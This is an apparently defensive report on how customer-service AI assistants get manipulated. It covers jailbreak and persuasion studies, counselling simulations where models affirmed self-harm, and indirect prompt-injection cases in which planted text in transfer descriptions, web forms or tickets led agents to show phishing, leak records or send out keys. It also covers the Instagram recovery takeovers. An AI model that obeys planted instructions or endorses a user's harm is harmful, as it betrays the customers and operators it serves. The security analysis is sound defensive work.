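| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% |
| Repeated insistence | 47.5% |
| Emotional appeals | 50% |
| Deception planned around the policy | 70% |

The well-known role-play jailbreak succeeded less often than simply asking. The gap was only six runs out of 80, too few to conclude that role-play made the assistant safer, but there is no sign that it helped the attacker. This is probably because a character without scruples adds nothing to the case for a refund. The airline's rules depend on facts, such as the type of ticket and whether the passenger bought insurance, and an attacker gains more by lying about those. Nakash and colleagues also found that attacks usually failed once an assistant recognised bad intent or refused firmly,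 and a familiar jailbreak reveals that intent immediately.

The second row of the table is also worrying because the assistant breaks its policy in two runs out of five when someone merely asks, which is a reliability problem even without an attack. GPT-4o is an old model, and its successors should follow policy better, but an operator who measures only how often clever attacks succeed would miss this problem.

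### Claiming to be someone else, or to be in need

The Decoder reports that Colin Fraser also manipulated the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot by pretending to be a manager there and telling it what deal to offer. He got the price of a Chevrolet Trax reduced from $18,633 to $17,300, with extras that included a luxury weekend. A dealer might conceivably have agreed to that price, unlike the $1 price for the Tahoe.

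A false claim of this sort works because the model receives only text, and an impostor can type the same words as a real manager. A human clerk might recognise a voice or ring the back office, but the model can check a claim only if the operator has connected it to a system that holds the answer, and even then it may not check. In the airline tests, the assistant sometimes accepted a passenger's false statement about the booking without verifying it. A claim to be in need instead gives the model a reason to make an exception and makes refusal look unkind, which the model has been trained to avoid.

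*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested these claims on newer models in a simulated online shop. The assistant had 33 tools and a written policy that explicitly banned what the attacker wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol played the attacker and could not see the policy or the tools. It had a story, a persona and a set of tactics, and it changed tactics as the assistant replied. The tactics could include urgency, claims of authority, supposed approval by an earlier agent, or a relative's claimed right to act for the customer. In one scenario, the customer tried to have a refund sent as a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval.

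There were 17 such scenarios, which the researchers varied to make 153 tasks. They also ran the tasks with an attacker that had a goal but no story or tactics to follow.

| Assistant | Failures against a plain attacker | Failures against stories and tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% |

The average across all six models in the study roughly doubled, from 20% to 39%, which clearly shows that the prepared stories matter. But Hashemi Rad and colleagues mixed several tactics in each attack, so these rates don't measure the effect of false authority alone.

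A failed task also does not always mean that the attacker won. In some tasks, the policy allowed an alternative, which the simulated customer requested after all their tactics had failed. The assistant also failed the task if it refused this request or handled it incorrectly. Honest customers would care about this kind of failure, and someone who first asked for too much should still get the refund that the policy permits. But this is a different harm from a stolen gift card, so the combined failure rate overstates how often the shop would lose money.

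The same false claims may work differently by telephone, because a voice service converts speech to text and back, and either step can introduce errors that a chat window doesn't have. Zhang's *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, another DEF CON 34 poster, describes a tool that places real calls to voice agents, speaks test scenarios and analyses the transcripts. The tool tests whether an agent will read out its system prompt or disclose information about other callers. The abstract gives no success rates, so the work gives operators a reason to test their phone lines but doesn't yet show how vulnerable those lines are.

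The shop's identity checks should keep unverified callers away from accounts, and making the model more sceptical can't replace those checks.

### Turning the operator's own persona against it

Operators choose a persona too. They usually want the model to be friendly, patient and eager to help, and this can be enough for an attacker to exploit. The DPD chatbot said it was swearing in order to be as helpful as possible. Beauchamp had set the operator's wish for a helpful chatbot against its wish for a polite one, without asking the chatbot to adopt a different persona.

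The danger is greater when the persona is empathetic and the user is, or appears to be, in distress. In *Do No Harm*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in psychological counselling by having one language model play a client while eight others, in turn, played the counsellor. They drew on published counselling dialogues to make the clients convincing, and gave each client a hidden aim, such as getting the counsellor to endorse self-harm or to support giving up treatment. The client changed its approach when the counsellor resisted. In blind comparisons, annotators with clinical experience nearly always judged the client's messages closer to a real patient's than those from four rival methods.

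On the study's main measure, the attack succeeded in 67% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. This measure counts any reply other than a refusal as a success for the attack, even a cautious one, though a careful and supportive reply may be better than a refusal for a person in distress. The study also reports a safety score that gives cautious replies half marks, and the two measures together show how many of the counted successes were cautious replies. For Qwen-3-14B, which had the 67% rate, about 52% of replies were cautious and only about 15% accepted the client's aim outright. For GPT-3.5, which had the 88% rate, about 48% were cautious and about 40% accepted the aim outright.

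The study's other measure, which is harder to dismiss, used an automated judge to check replies for four specific harms. The judge marked between 71% and 89% of replies unsafe. On average, it found "toxic empathy", in which the model affirms a harmful belief or behaviour to preserve its rapport with the client, in 44% of replies. None of the rival methods produced it in more than 25%. In 12% of replies, the model passed itself off as a clinician or gave a diagnosis without the necessary disclaimers. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 87.5% of 48 sampled exchanges, which is decent agreement, though the sample is small.

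Xu and colleagues' results only weakly support their suggestion that models trained for counselling are predisposed to put rapport first. The two counselling models had rates of 84% and 86%, but Llama-3.1-8B, a general model of similar size, also had 84%.

Users can also draw a model away from its intended behaviour without meaning to. Lu and colleagues found that coding questions and other bounded tasks kept models close to the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature made them drift from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. A shop's chatbot mostly handles bounded tasks, such as a complaint about a broken kettle, so it may well stay near its usual persona most of the time. A benefits or debt service, however, regularly hears from frightened people. Neither study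 tested such a service, and the counselling results are a poor guide to how often its chatbot would fail, but they do show which conversations its operator should test first.

A model's memory of the user may make manipulation easier. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared models that remembered earlier conversations with models that also had an explicit profile of the user. The profile raised attack success by about a further 7%, with the sharpest increases on self-harm and medical advice. The suggested explanation is that a profile makes a harmful request look like a personal need, which draws a more sympathetic answer. The finding is relevant to the planned GOV.UK assistant, which is meant to remember people between visits, although the experiments used personal chatbots and not a government one.

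### Pressure over many turns

An attacker who fails once can stay in the conversation and try again. Nakash and colleagues found that an assistant which rejected a false premise early on would often accept it when the attacker slipped it back in later.

Gradual pressure can also change a model's persona. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, gave models a set of personality traits and then spread contrary cues through the user's messages. Over the conversation, the models moved towards the opposite traits in customer support, tutoring and mental health settings, while their performance on reasoning tests fell only slightly. An operator who monitored only the quality of the answers might therefore miss that a chatbot had become curt or careless. The experiment measured the change in personality, but not whether it led models to break rules,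 such as those on refunds.

Longer conversations alone do not seem to weaken models. In *Persistent Personas?*, models with an assigned persona refused more harmful requests as the conversation went on, and ended up refusing about as often as models with no persona. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found that spreading the same attack over more, shorter turns did not by itself raise Mistral Large 3's failure rate, but a commanding tone raised it by about 6.5 percentage points.

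Every model the researchers tested failed more often when the customer first made a legitimate, unrelated request, such as naming a person to collect an order, and began the attack only after the assistant had fulfilled it. The average failure rate rose from 39% to 56%. For the two models where the researchers could compare conversations of similar length, the failure rate was still higher with the legitimate request than without it, 57% against 40%, so the extra turns cannot account for the difference.

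Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the effect to trust and rapport built by the first task. A simpler possible explanation is that, after this task, the conversation contains a request the assistant has granted, and a model that works by continuing text may tend to continue that pattern. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Sending GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash the whole policy again just before the attack did not solve the problem. Their combined failure rate was 51% with this reminder and 50% without it. Reminders had helped the older models in the IBM tests, but there the assistant received them before every reply.

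Good behaviour earlier in a chat is no evidence that the next request is honest, so the payment software should apply the same limit to the tenth message as to the first.

### Is an embarrassing transcript a breach?

Horwitz told Business Insider that the people laughing at the Chevrolet chatbot had come for "silly tricks", which anyone who wants them can get from a chatbot. The chatbot had disclosed no confidential data, and ordinary shoppers use it to ask about brake lights and service appointments. On this view, a breach occurs only when someone obtains data, money or access they should not have, so a screenshot of a foolish answer does not count. Government Digital Service staff took a similar view before the 2024 pilot of GOV.UK Chat, although they had already jailbroken it in their own tests.

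Horwitz's reply accurately describes what happened in Watsonville. The chatbot had no means of selling a Tahoe, even though it could write that it had sold one. Operators who treat every rude poem a chatbot writes as a security incident will waste effort they could spend securing the refund tool.

The harm a manipulative customer can cause depends on what the service can do. A customer who gets a chatbot to agree to a one-dollar sale and one who talks a shop's assistant into issuing an unauthorised gift card both exploit the model's tendency to go along with the user, but other software acts on the model's agreement only in the second case. An embarrassing transcript from a service that only answers questions is therefore a warning that does little harm, and the operator should act on it before connecting any tools. Fullpath planned to use its logs to tighten its chatbot's limits.

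Some conversations harm the user without any security breach. When a model tells a distressed person that their plan to hurt themselves makes sense, it puts that person at risk even though every access control has worked.

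## Instructions hidden in material the service reads

An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection never has to open the chat window. The attack is a chain of four events. Somebody outside the organisation gets a piece of text into a place the service reads. The service retrieves it, usually because a customer or a member of staff has asked about something related. The model treats part of it as an instruction, which can happen because instructions and data reach the model as one sequence. The model's next reply or tool call then harms the customer, the operator or somebody whose records the operator holds. For a single attempt, the probability of harm is a product:

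P(harm) = P(planted) × P(retrieved | planted) × P(obeyed | retrieved) × P(harm | obeyed)

If any factor is zero, the attack fails. Better training lowers only the probability that the model obeys the hidden instructions. The operator has much control over the other factors, by deciding who can write to the service's sources, what the service retrieves and what the model can do afterwards.

### The first full account

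Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack and gave the first systematic description of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could leave text on a web page for a search tool to find, send it by email, hide it in an image, or trick users into pasting it into a chat.

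The researchers tested the idea on applications they had built around OpenAI's models, with simulated tools for search, email, an address book and a memory. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in a user's browser. They put hidden text in pages on their own machines so that the public would not come across it.

Bing Chat normally ended a conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it followed similar text that it read on a web page. The effect usually lasted for the rest of the session. Planted text could also leave the details of the deception to the model. In one test, the text gave little more than the aim of persuading the user, and the model decided on its own to ask about the user's job and then offer a link. In another test, a model saved part of the planted text to its memory. In a new session, it came back under the attacker's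 influence when the user asked about the earlier conversation.

The researchers demonstrated the attacks on products from early 2023 and did not measure how often the attacks worked. Their account is now mainly of historical interest, although the cases that security firms disclosed in 2025 and 2026 follow the same sequence of steps.

### A two-cent transfer at Bunq

Bunq is a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Its assistant, Finn, answers questions about spending and handles customer support in 38 languages, according to bunq (2025). The bank says Finn accounts for around 97% of support activity, as Wilson (2026) reports in *How bunq’s Finn Evolved From AI Search to a Multilingual Financial Assistant*.

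The security company Blue41 found that an outsider could manipulate the bank Bunq's assistant by sending a customer money. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, trace the flaw to the transfer's description field, which the sender writes and the assistant passed to the model with the rest of the transaction record. The testers sent €0.02 with instructions in that field. When the account holder asked to see recent transactions, the assistant showed a fake request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank.

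This is phishing, in which a message impersonates a trusted organisation to get passwords or other details. Customers can often spot a phishing email by its sender or its vague wording. This message appeared inside the bank's own app and could refer to real transactions, so it lacked those signs.

In Blue41's tests, Bunq's guardrails detected a crude injection with high confidence but missed a more careful one that resembled an ordinary transaction description. The text looked harmless until the assistant retrieved it and passed it to the model.

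Blue41 discussed possible fixes with Bunq, including sending the model fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in replies and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Vissers and Van hamme do not say which of these the bank adopted, but they report that joint testing confirmed the fix. They describe a controlled demonstration in which no customer lost money. The account is the testers' own, and Blue41 has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells monitoring for AI agents. Another version of Blue41's write-up refers to Bunq only as a leading European bank.

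For this attack to work, the assistant only had to read an account and talk to its owner, who would have done the damage by following the link. The assistant did not need to be able to move money.

### Customer records from a replica agent

*A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports on a demonstration at DEF CON in August 2025 by researchers at Zenity, a security company. They replicated a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building automated agents, and that Microsoft had published as an example. They connected the replica to a test copy of Salesforce, software in which companies keep their customer records. The replica acted on an outsider's instructions without human approval, revealed its internal tools and knowledge, and disclosed complete customer records.

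The agent was vulnerable because it accepted messages from strangers while it had access to everyone's records. The case is close to direct injection because the attacker contacted the agent directly. But when an agent handles incoming mail unattended, there is no honest user in the conversation to notice something odd, and the people at risk are the company's other customers.

No real records leaked, because the database was a test copy. Microsoft confirmed that the injection no longer worked, and Zenity's summary, *Pwn the Enterprise*, lists the problem as fixed and records a bounty of $8,000. "Fixed" means only that this particular injection fails. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, called such hijacking "not a vulnerability you can fix" and something that companies will have to manage. Zenity also found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents that outsiders could reach on the public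 internet, but that figure doesn't show how many could disclose private data.

At the same event, Zenity demonstrated an attack on Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant for staff. An outsider submitted a support case through a public web form. When an employee later asked Einstein about open cases, the assistant changed the email addresses in the company's contact records to ones the attacker had chosen. Later messages to customers would have passed through the attacker's server. Salesforce told Zenity that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it, but gave no date for a fix.

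Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that on 14 August 2025 the company began requiring a person to confirm before Einstein or Agentforce, its platform for building AI agents, updates a customer's contact details. On 25 August Salesforce extended the requirement to other actions, including cancelling orders and resetting passwords. Both notices give prompt injection as the reason. The timing fits Zenity's demonstration, but neither notice mentions it.

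### ForcedLeak and the forms that followed

On 28 July 2025, the security company Noma reported a flaw in Agentforce that it named ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 on the standard ten-point scale. The flaw affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns entries in a public web form into records of potential customers.

An attacker could put instructions in a form, and Salesforce would store them as customer data. When an employee asked Agentforce about the record, the model processed the attacker's instructions along with the employee's question, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* explains. The attacker also needed a way to get the data out. Salesforce allowed its software to contact a list of web domains, and the registration of one had expired, so anyone could have bought it cheaply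 and used it to receive contact details, sales plans and internal messages.

Salesforce took back control of the domain and said it had "released patches that prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs". According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with the software, Salesforce began enforcing trusted addresses on 8 September, six weeks after Noma's report. Noma showed what an attacker could have done, but these accounts describe no actual theft.

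The patch blocked the route by which data left, but strangers' text could still reach the agent because a sales form has to accept it. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports a similar problem, made public in April 2026, in which text in a public Agentforce form could make the agent email out customer data. A form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, allowed a similar attack on a Copilot agent, with a severity of 7.5. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) credits both discoveries to Capsule Security. Microsoft and Salesforce patched the flaws, but an operator should expect more of them as long as its agents read public forms and can send messages.

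### What attackers have done outside tests

None of the Bunq, Copilot Studio or ForcedLeak accounts describes a criminal attack. Criminals did steal Salesforce data in 2025, but the thefts that Mitchell describes relied on deceiving people. In one, criminals posing as human resources or IT staff fooled employees at Workday, a business software company, by phone or in writing. In another, they persuaded administrators to install a fake version of a Salesforce tool and got into a Google database.

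The best public evidence of indirect injection by real outsiders comes from the open web. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, a monthly archive of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, used Gemini to judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a particular business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and often looked like experiments. This malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give its size.

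Other companies have found injections with a clearer criminal purpose. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint also detected live examples on public websites. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that by July another firm, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text intended to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

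Most of this text is aimed at agents that browse the web, and a bank's assistant that reads only the bank's own records would never encounter it. But a search of public pages can't find instructions in a payment reference or a private ticket queue. Google's search for familiar phrases would probably also have missed the wording that got past Bunq's guardrails, which was designed to look ordinary. The evidence supports treating the attack as practical and as one that takes few resources, but it can't be used to estimate how often criminals attack customer-service systems this way.

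### Fields that outsiders can write to

Vissers and Van hamme warn that many of the fields an assistant reads were never meant to carry trusted instructions. Developers designed them for people, or for software that only stored the text. An operator can find these fields by checking who could have written each item the model might read.

| Field | Who can write to it | When the model might read it |
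|---|---|---|
| Enquiry, complaint and sales forms | Anyone who can open the website | When staff ask about new cases or leads |
| Support emails and tickets | Anyone with the support address | When an agent sorts, summarises or answers them |
| Attachments and uploaded documents | The customer, or whoever gave the customer the file | When the customer asks what a document means |
| Payment references and merchant details | Anyone who pays the customer, or a shop the customer uses | When the customer asks about transactions |
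| Reviews and product descriptions | Buyers and outside sellers | When a shopper asks for a comparison |
| Public comments and forum posts | Anyone with an account, and sometimes anyone at all | When the service searches them for answers |

Several of these rows describe attacks that do not involve the customer chatbot. ForcedLeak and Zenity's attack on Einstein both ran when an employee asked an internal assistant an ordinary question, so an operator that tests only its public chatbot would miss them.

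Text sent to a support team can also reach software used by other teams. Zenity found hundreds of company email addresses that automatically turn incoming messages into tickets in Jira, a work-tracking program. In its demonstration, a software developer asked the coding assistant Cursor to look at such tickets. One contained an outsider's instructions, and the assistant followed them, collecting passwords and keys from the developer's computer and sending them out. Cursor's maker called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. A support inbox isn't such a source, so the operator has to treat a ticket as a stranger's text even after software has copied it into an internal system.

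### Poisoned knowledge bases

Instructions hidden in a shared knowledge base can reach everyone who asks a related question, whereas those in a payment reference reach only one customer's assistant. Attackers poison a knowledge base by adding or altering material in it, so that the service retrieves their text along with genuine guidance. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility even for systems that never search the web, since somebody has to supply their documents.

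The planted text may contain instructions, such as to leave out a certain source or summarise a document wrongly, or it may just be false. If a company indexes its customer forum and a post gives the wrong number for the fraud helpline, the model may repeat that number while following its instructions correctly. A filter for hidden commands won't catch the post because it contains none, so the operator has to do the editorial work of checking where the material came from and whether it is true.

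GOV.UK Chat avoids most of this risk because only government departments can publish the guidance it reads, so most attackers have almost no chance of planting text there. An editor may also notice an odd passage before publication, and the publishing system can link each change to a login. Text in a public comment section needs no approval, and its author may be untraceable.

Even if only authorised publishers can edit the pages a service reads, an attacker could steal a publisher's login and alter one, and users would have more reason to believe the altered page because it came from the government. Users can also bring in hidden instructions, since somebody who receives a suspicious letter about a tax refund may well paste it into the chat and ask whether it is genuine. If the service cannot access records or take actions, those instructions could do little beyond distorting the answer,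 but a distorted answer might be enough for the fraud to succeed.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a system is at risk of data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker's text can then direct the model to find the private data and send it to the attacker.

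| Service | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunq's assistant | The customer's transactions | Transfer descriptions | A link or request that the customer acts on |
| Zenity's replica agent | Customer records in a test database | Messages from outsiders | The agent's own communication with outsiders |
| Agentforce before the ForcedLeak patch | Contacts, sales plans and internal messages | A public web form | Requests to the expired domain |
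| GOV.UK Chat | The user's own earlier messages | Only what the user brings in | No tool for sending data |

Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison considers this the only reliable protection, because even a filter that stops 99% of attempts will eventually let a determined attacker through. At two cents per Bunq transfer, a hundred attempts would cost the attacker €2.

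Many services need two of the three conditions to do their work. A bank's assistant is of little use if it can't see transactions, and customers often want to know what a payment reference said. Some designs keep untrusted text out of the step where the model chooses actions, but the usual fix is to block the route by which data could leave. Willison notes that vendors have fixed most of the reported cases this way, as Salesforce did with ForcedLeak.

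However, routes out of the system are easy to overlook. Any tool that contacts a web address can send data out in the address itself, even if it only loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. Many chatbots also offer to email customers a copy of the conversation. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how a researcher used this feature to make companies send phishing emails from their own support addresses. The companies had presumably added the feature as a convenience, and few people would think to draw it on a diagram as a route out.

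The trifecta tests only for data theft, so a service that passes can still do harm. Zenity's attack on Einstein altered contact records without first sending anything out, and an attacker can plant a false helpline number without access to private data or a way to send it out. To guard against such attacks, the operator has to consider what the model can change and what its users are likely to believe.

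## Identity checks, permissions and account takeover

A language model produces only text, so it can harm an account only when other software acts on that text. If an assistant has permissions that a stranger lacks, and nothing outside the model checks who the stranger is, the stranger can take over someone else's account just by asking. Strangers took over Instagram accounts this way for about six weeks in spring 2026.

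### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who somebody is, and authorisation determines what that person may do. A bank customer authenticates with a password and perhaps a code from her phone. The bank then authorises her to see her own transactions but not her neighbour's.

Authentication and authorisation can fail independently. A thief who has a customer's password gets past authentication, and the authorisation rules then correctly give him everything that customer is entitled to. If authorisation fails instead, a customer who has signed in as herself can see another customer's transactions just by asking for them.

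A language model makes both steps easier to get wrong because it sits between the person and the software that holds the records. Suppose a customer signs in to the online shop and asks about an order. The model produces a tool call containing an order number, and the order software has to decide whether to answer. Call the signed-in customer *P*, the assistant's own account on the shop's systems *M*, the requested action *a* and the order *x*. The software could apply either of these rules:

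Safe: carry out *a* on *x* only if *P* may do *a* to *x*

Unsafe: carry out *a* on *x* only if *M* may do *a* to *x*

The condition in the unsafe rule is almost always true, because the shop gave the assistant access to every order so that it could serve every customer. The two rules give the same results when customers ask about their own orders, so a demonstration limited to such requests would not show the shop's managers which rule the software applies.

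The safe rule also depends on where the software gets *P*. If the sign-in system supplies it, nothing in the chat can change it, but if the model supplies it in the tool call, a customer may be able to change it by typing someone else's name.

### How an assistant becomes a confused deputy

Under the unsafe rule, the shop's model is a confused deputy, because a customer can get it to use powers that the customer lacks. The customer does not have to steal a password or break into a server. The shop's records would show an approved assistant making a permitted request, so the misuse would be hard to spot afterwards.

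David C describes an "attractively simple" remedy from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Whenever a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A model that reads email from strangers would then have only a stranger's privileges, and an attacker who manipulated it would gain nothing.

*Confused Deputies in Slack*, a DEF CON 34 poster by Beede, describes a month of authorised attacks on two assistants that a company's staff used inside Slack, a workplace messaging service. The assistants acted through service accounts, which are logins that belong to software, and these accounts had more privileges than the employee making the request. In conversations with several participants, an assistant leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Access to GitHub, where developers store code, continued after someone had explicitly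 disconnected it.

Both assistants served staff, and the abstract gives no success rates. But customer service also has shared conversations, such as a support ticket that a customer, her son and a member of staff can all write in. The software then has to choose whose permissions to apply, and the model's guess about who wrote the latest message is a poor basis for that choice.

The remedy that David C describes does not work for account recovery. Someone who is locked out cannot sign in, so the model would have only a stranger's privileges and could not help them. A recovery service gives control of an account to someone who has failed the usual authentication, so it needs other evidence of identity, typically that the person can receive a message at an email address or phone number already on the account. Anyone who gets past the check on that evidence can take over the whole account.

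### The Instagram takeovers

Meta had a reasonable case for automating account recovery. Its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that, with help from AI, the relative success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year, and that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide. A recovery process can fail by turning away an owner or by letting in an impostor, and the higher success rate is evidence only about the first kind of failure.

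Meta launched its support assistant widely on 19 March 2026. It promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish", typically responding in under five seconds, and listed password resets among the actions the assistant could take (Meta, 2026). Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who could not log in, beginning with selected cases in the US and Canada. It said that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions about content and accounts, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

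Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), which the company sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June, describes a flaw in High Touch Support, an AI-assisted account recovery tool for Instagram. Someone who was locked out could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address they gave differed from the one on the account, but it did not check this properly and sent links to addresses that had no connection with the account.

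Anyone who received such a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Attackers could trigger resets on accounts with this protection but could not take them over, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, which the site corrected on 10 June.

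According to Meta's filing in Maine, reported in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. Some people may have known of the flaw before the breach began, as Engadget cites a report that users of the messaging app Telegram had been discussing it since March. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reports that word of the flaw spread through several Telegram channels on 31 May, the day Meta discovered the breach.

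The March launch announcement described a different AI system, then in early tests, that had prevented an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. That system, whatever it covered by April, did not stop the Instagram takeovers, which continued for six weeks.

Meta told Maine that 20,225 people were potentially affected, including 30 in that state. In its Nebraska notice, which covers 37 users, Meta calls the count an upper bound because some of the people who logged in after a reset may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* applies the same caution to the total of 20,225. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, instead reports the total as the minimum number of people Meta had notified. On 5 June Meta was still planning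 to send formal notifications, although Instagram had already warned some users earlier that week.

The count includes only people without two-factor authentication whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. It leaves out anyone whose password an outsider reset without then getting into the account, so it is a poor measure of how many resets the flaw allowed.

Meta said it did not know what personal information the intruders had seen, if any. The accounts could have contained private messages, dates of birth, contact details and links to other services. Some of the hackers wanted the usernames themselves, because collectors pay for short ones. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers claimed to have taken usernames that would resell for more than half a million dollars in total.

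Others posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. The Obama account became the best-known example. However, while Meta confirmed the hack, it disputed that the hacker had used this flaw, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

It is also unclear when the takeovers stopped. Meta says it disabled the tool on 31 May and cancelled the reset links already sent. Its spokesman Andy Stone said on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Those channels were advertising stolen usernames, so their claim is weak evidence, and some of the users may have only just noticed an earlier theft. Whittaker nevertheless describes the hacks as lasting into that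 week.

Meta said in its notice of 5 June that it would repair the faulty check before turning the tool back on, so "resolved" did not mean that it had already done so. The company also forced the affected accounts through a security check and told their owners to set new passwords.

### Was the chatbot tricked?

Much of the press, including Whittaker, Gizmodo and Krebs on Security, reported that hackers had "tricked" the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots, like human support staff, are eager to help and vulnerable to persuasion. On this reading, the takeovers were a persona exploit in which attackers persuaded the model by falsely claiming to be the account owner.

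Meta gave a different explanation in its notice. It wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" had caused the email comparison to fail. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that some internal checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

The videos that hackers posted show somebody making a request and the assistant complying. They do not reveal whether the model abandoned a rule or passed a routine request to software with a broken check, because the conversation would look the same in either case.

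But the request in the videos was plain. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report, described hackers who just asked for a change of email address. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that allowed a takeover in one go. The hackers also used some deception outside the chat, but they told the assistant that the account was theirs. Every user of a recovery tool makes the same claim, and such tools exist because most of those users are telling the truth.

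Meta's explanation also deserves some weight because the company gave it in a formal notice to state officials and named a specific fault and repair. But Meta has an interest in protecting its assistant's reputation, and it holds the code and logs that could confirm the explanation.

Two-factor authentication stopped the attackers regardless of what the assistant wrote, so at least one check outside the model worked. This doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations, because a separate login check would also have stopped someone who had persuaded the model.

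Reporters and Meta also differ on what happened. Reporters say the assistant linked a new email address to the account, whereas Meta says the system sent a reset link to an address that was not on the account. The difference matters to designers because if an assistant can change the address on file, comparing addresses before a reset offers little protection, as the new address will match. An operator therefore has to protect changes to contact details as carefully as password resets. Salesforce began requiring human confirmation for both in August 2025, nine months before Meta discovered its flaw.

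Meta is probably right about the immediate fault, but its statement that the AI agent was not to blame covers less than it seems to. If the tool functioned as intended, Meta intended it to accept an address from an unverified person and rely on other software to reject a wrong one. This division of work is sensible because models are poorly suited to checking identity, but it makes the other software's check essential. Meta put an assistant in front of software whose check did not work.

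Some human agents would have verified the requester's identity before making the change, but thieves have fooled or bribed others in such jobs. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have checked, yet the same article lists bribed telecom insiders among the older ways of stealing valuable usernames. Instagram's human support was also flawed. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog's complaint that recovering an account could take weeks, and hacking victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a person.

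The stronger argument for human agents is that a thief who deceives one agent still has to deceive the next, whereas anyone who learns about a missing check in software can exploit it in the same way at any hour. This argument applies to an ordinary web form as much as to a chatbot.

### What each explanation means for a threat model

The two explanations put the fault at different trust boundaries, and would lead a team to run different tests.

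| | If attackers persuaded the model | If the email check failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust boundary | Between the user and the model | Between the model and the recovery software |
| Threat to record | A false claim changes what the model requests | The software carries out a request without verifying who will benefit |
| Useful test | Try many kinds of false claim in conversation | Give the recovery software an address that does not match and confirm that it refuses |
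| Repair | Change the model's training or instructions, or remove its power to request resets | Correct the check and look for the same fault in other recovery processes |
| Remaining risk | A new story may succeed | Another route may lack the check |

A team that accepted only the press's explanation might spend months training the model to recognise suspicious requests. If Meta's explanation is correct, that training would have caught some impostors, but any who sounded ordinary could still have used the reset function. It would probably also have turned away some real account owners, since people who have just lost an account tend to write in a hurry and get details wrong.

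A team that accepted only Meta's explanation might fix the comparison and change nothing else. The assistant could still start a reset for anyone, so the next fault in the software behind it would be just as serious. Meta's plan to review similar recovery processes across its platforms would address part of this risk.

The email check is easier to test than a model's judgement of a stranger's story, because nobody can list all the stories a stranger might tell. The correct result of the email check is known in advance for any account and address, so a test can run automatically each time a developer changes the code.

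The team could have foreseen the threat without knowing which explanation was right. David C's test assumes that the attacker can use every tool the model can call, so a stranger can request a reset for any account and give any email address. Someone could have written that entry in March, before the first takeover, and the next question would have been what software would refuse the request. STRIDE classifies the false claim to own the account as spoofing and the control the stranger gains as elevation of privilege.

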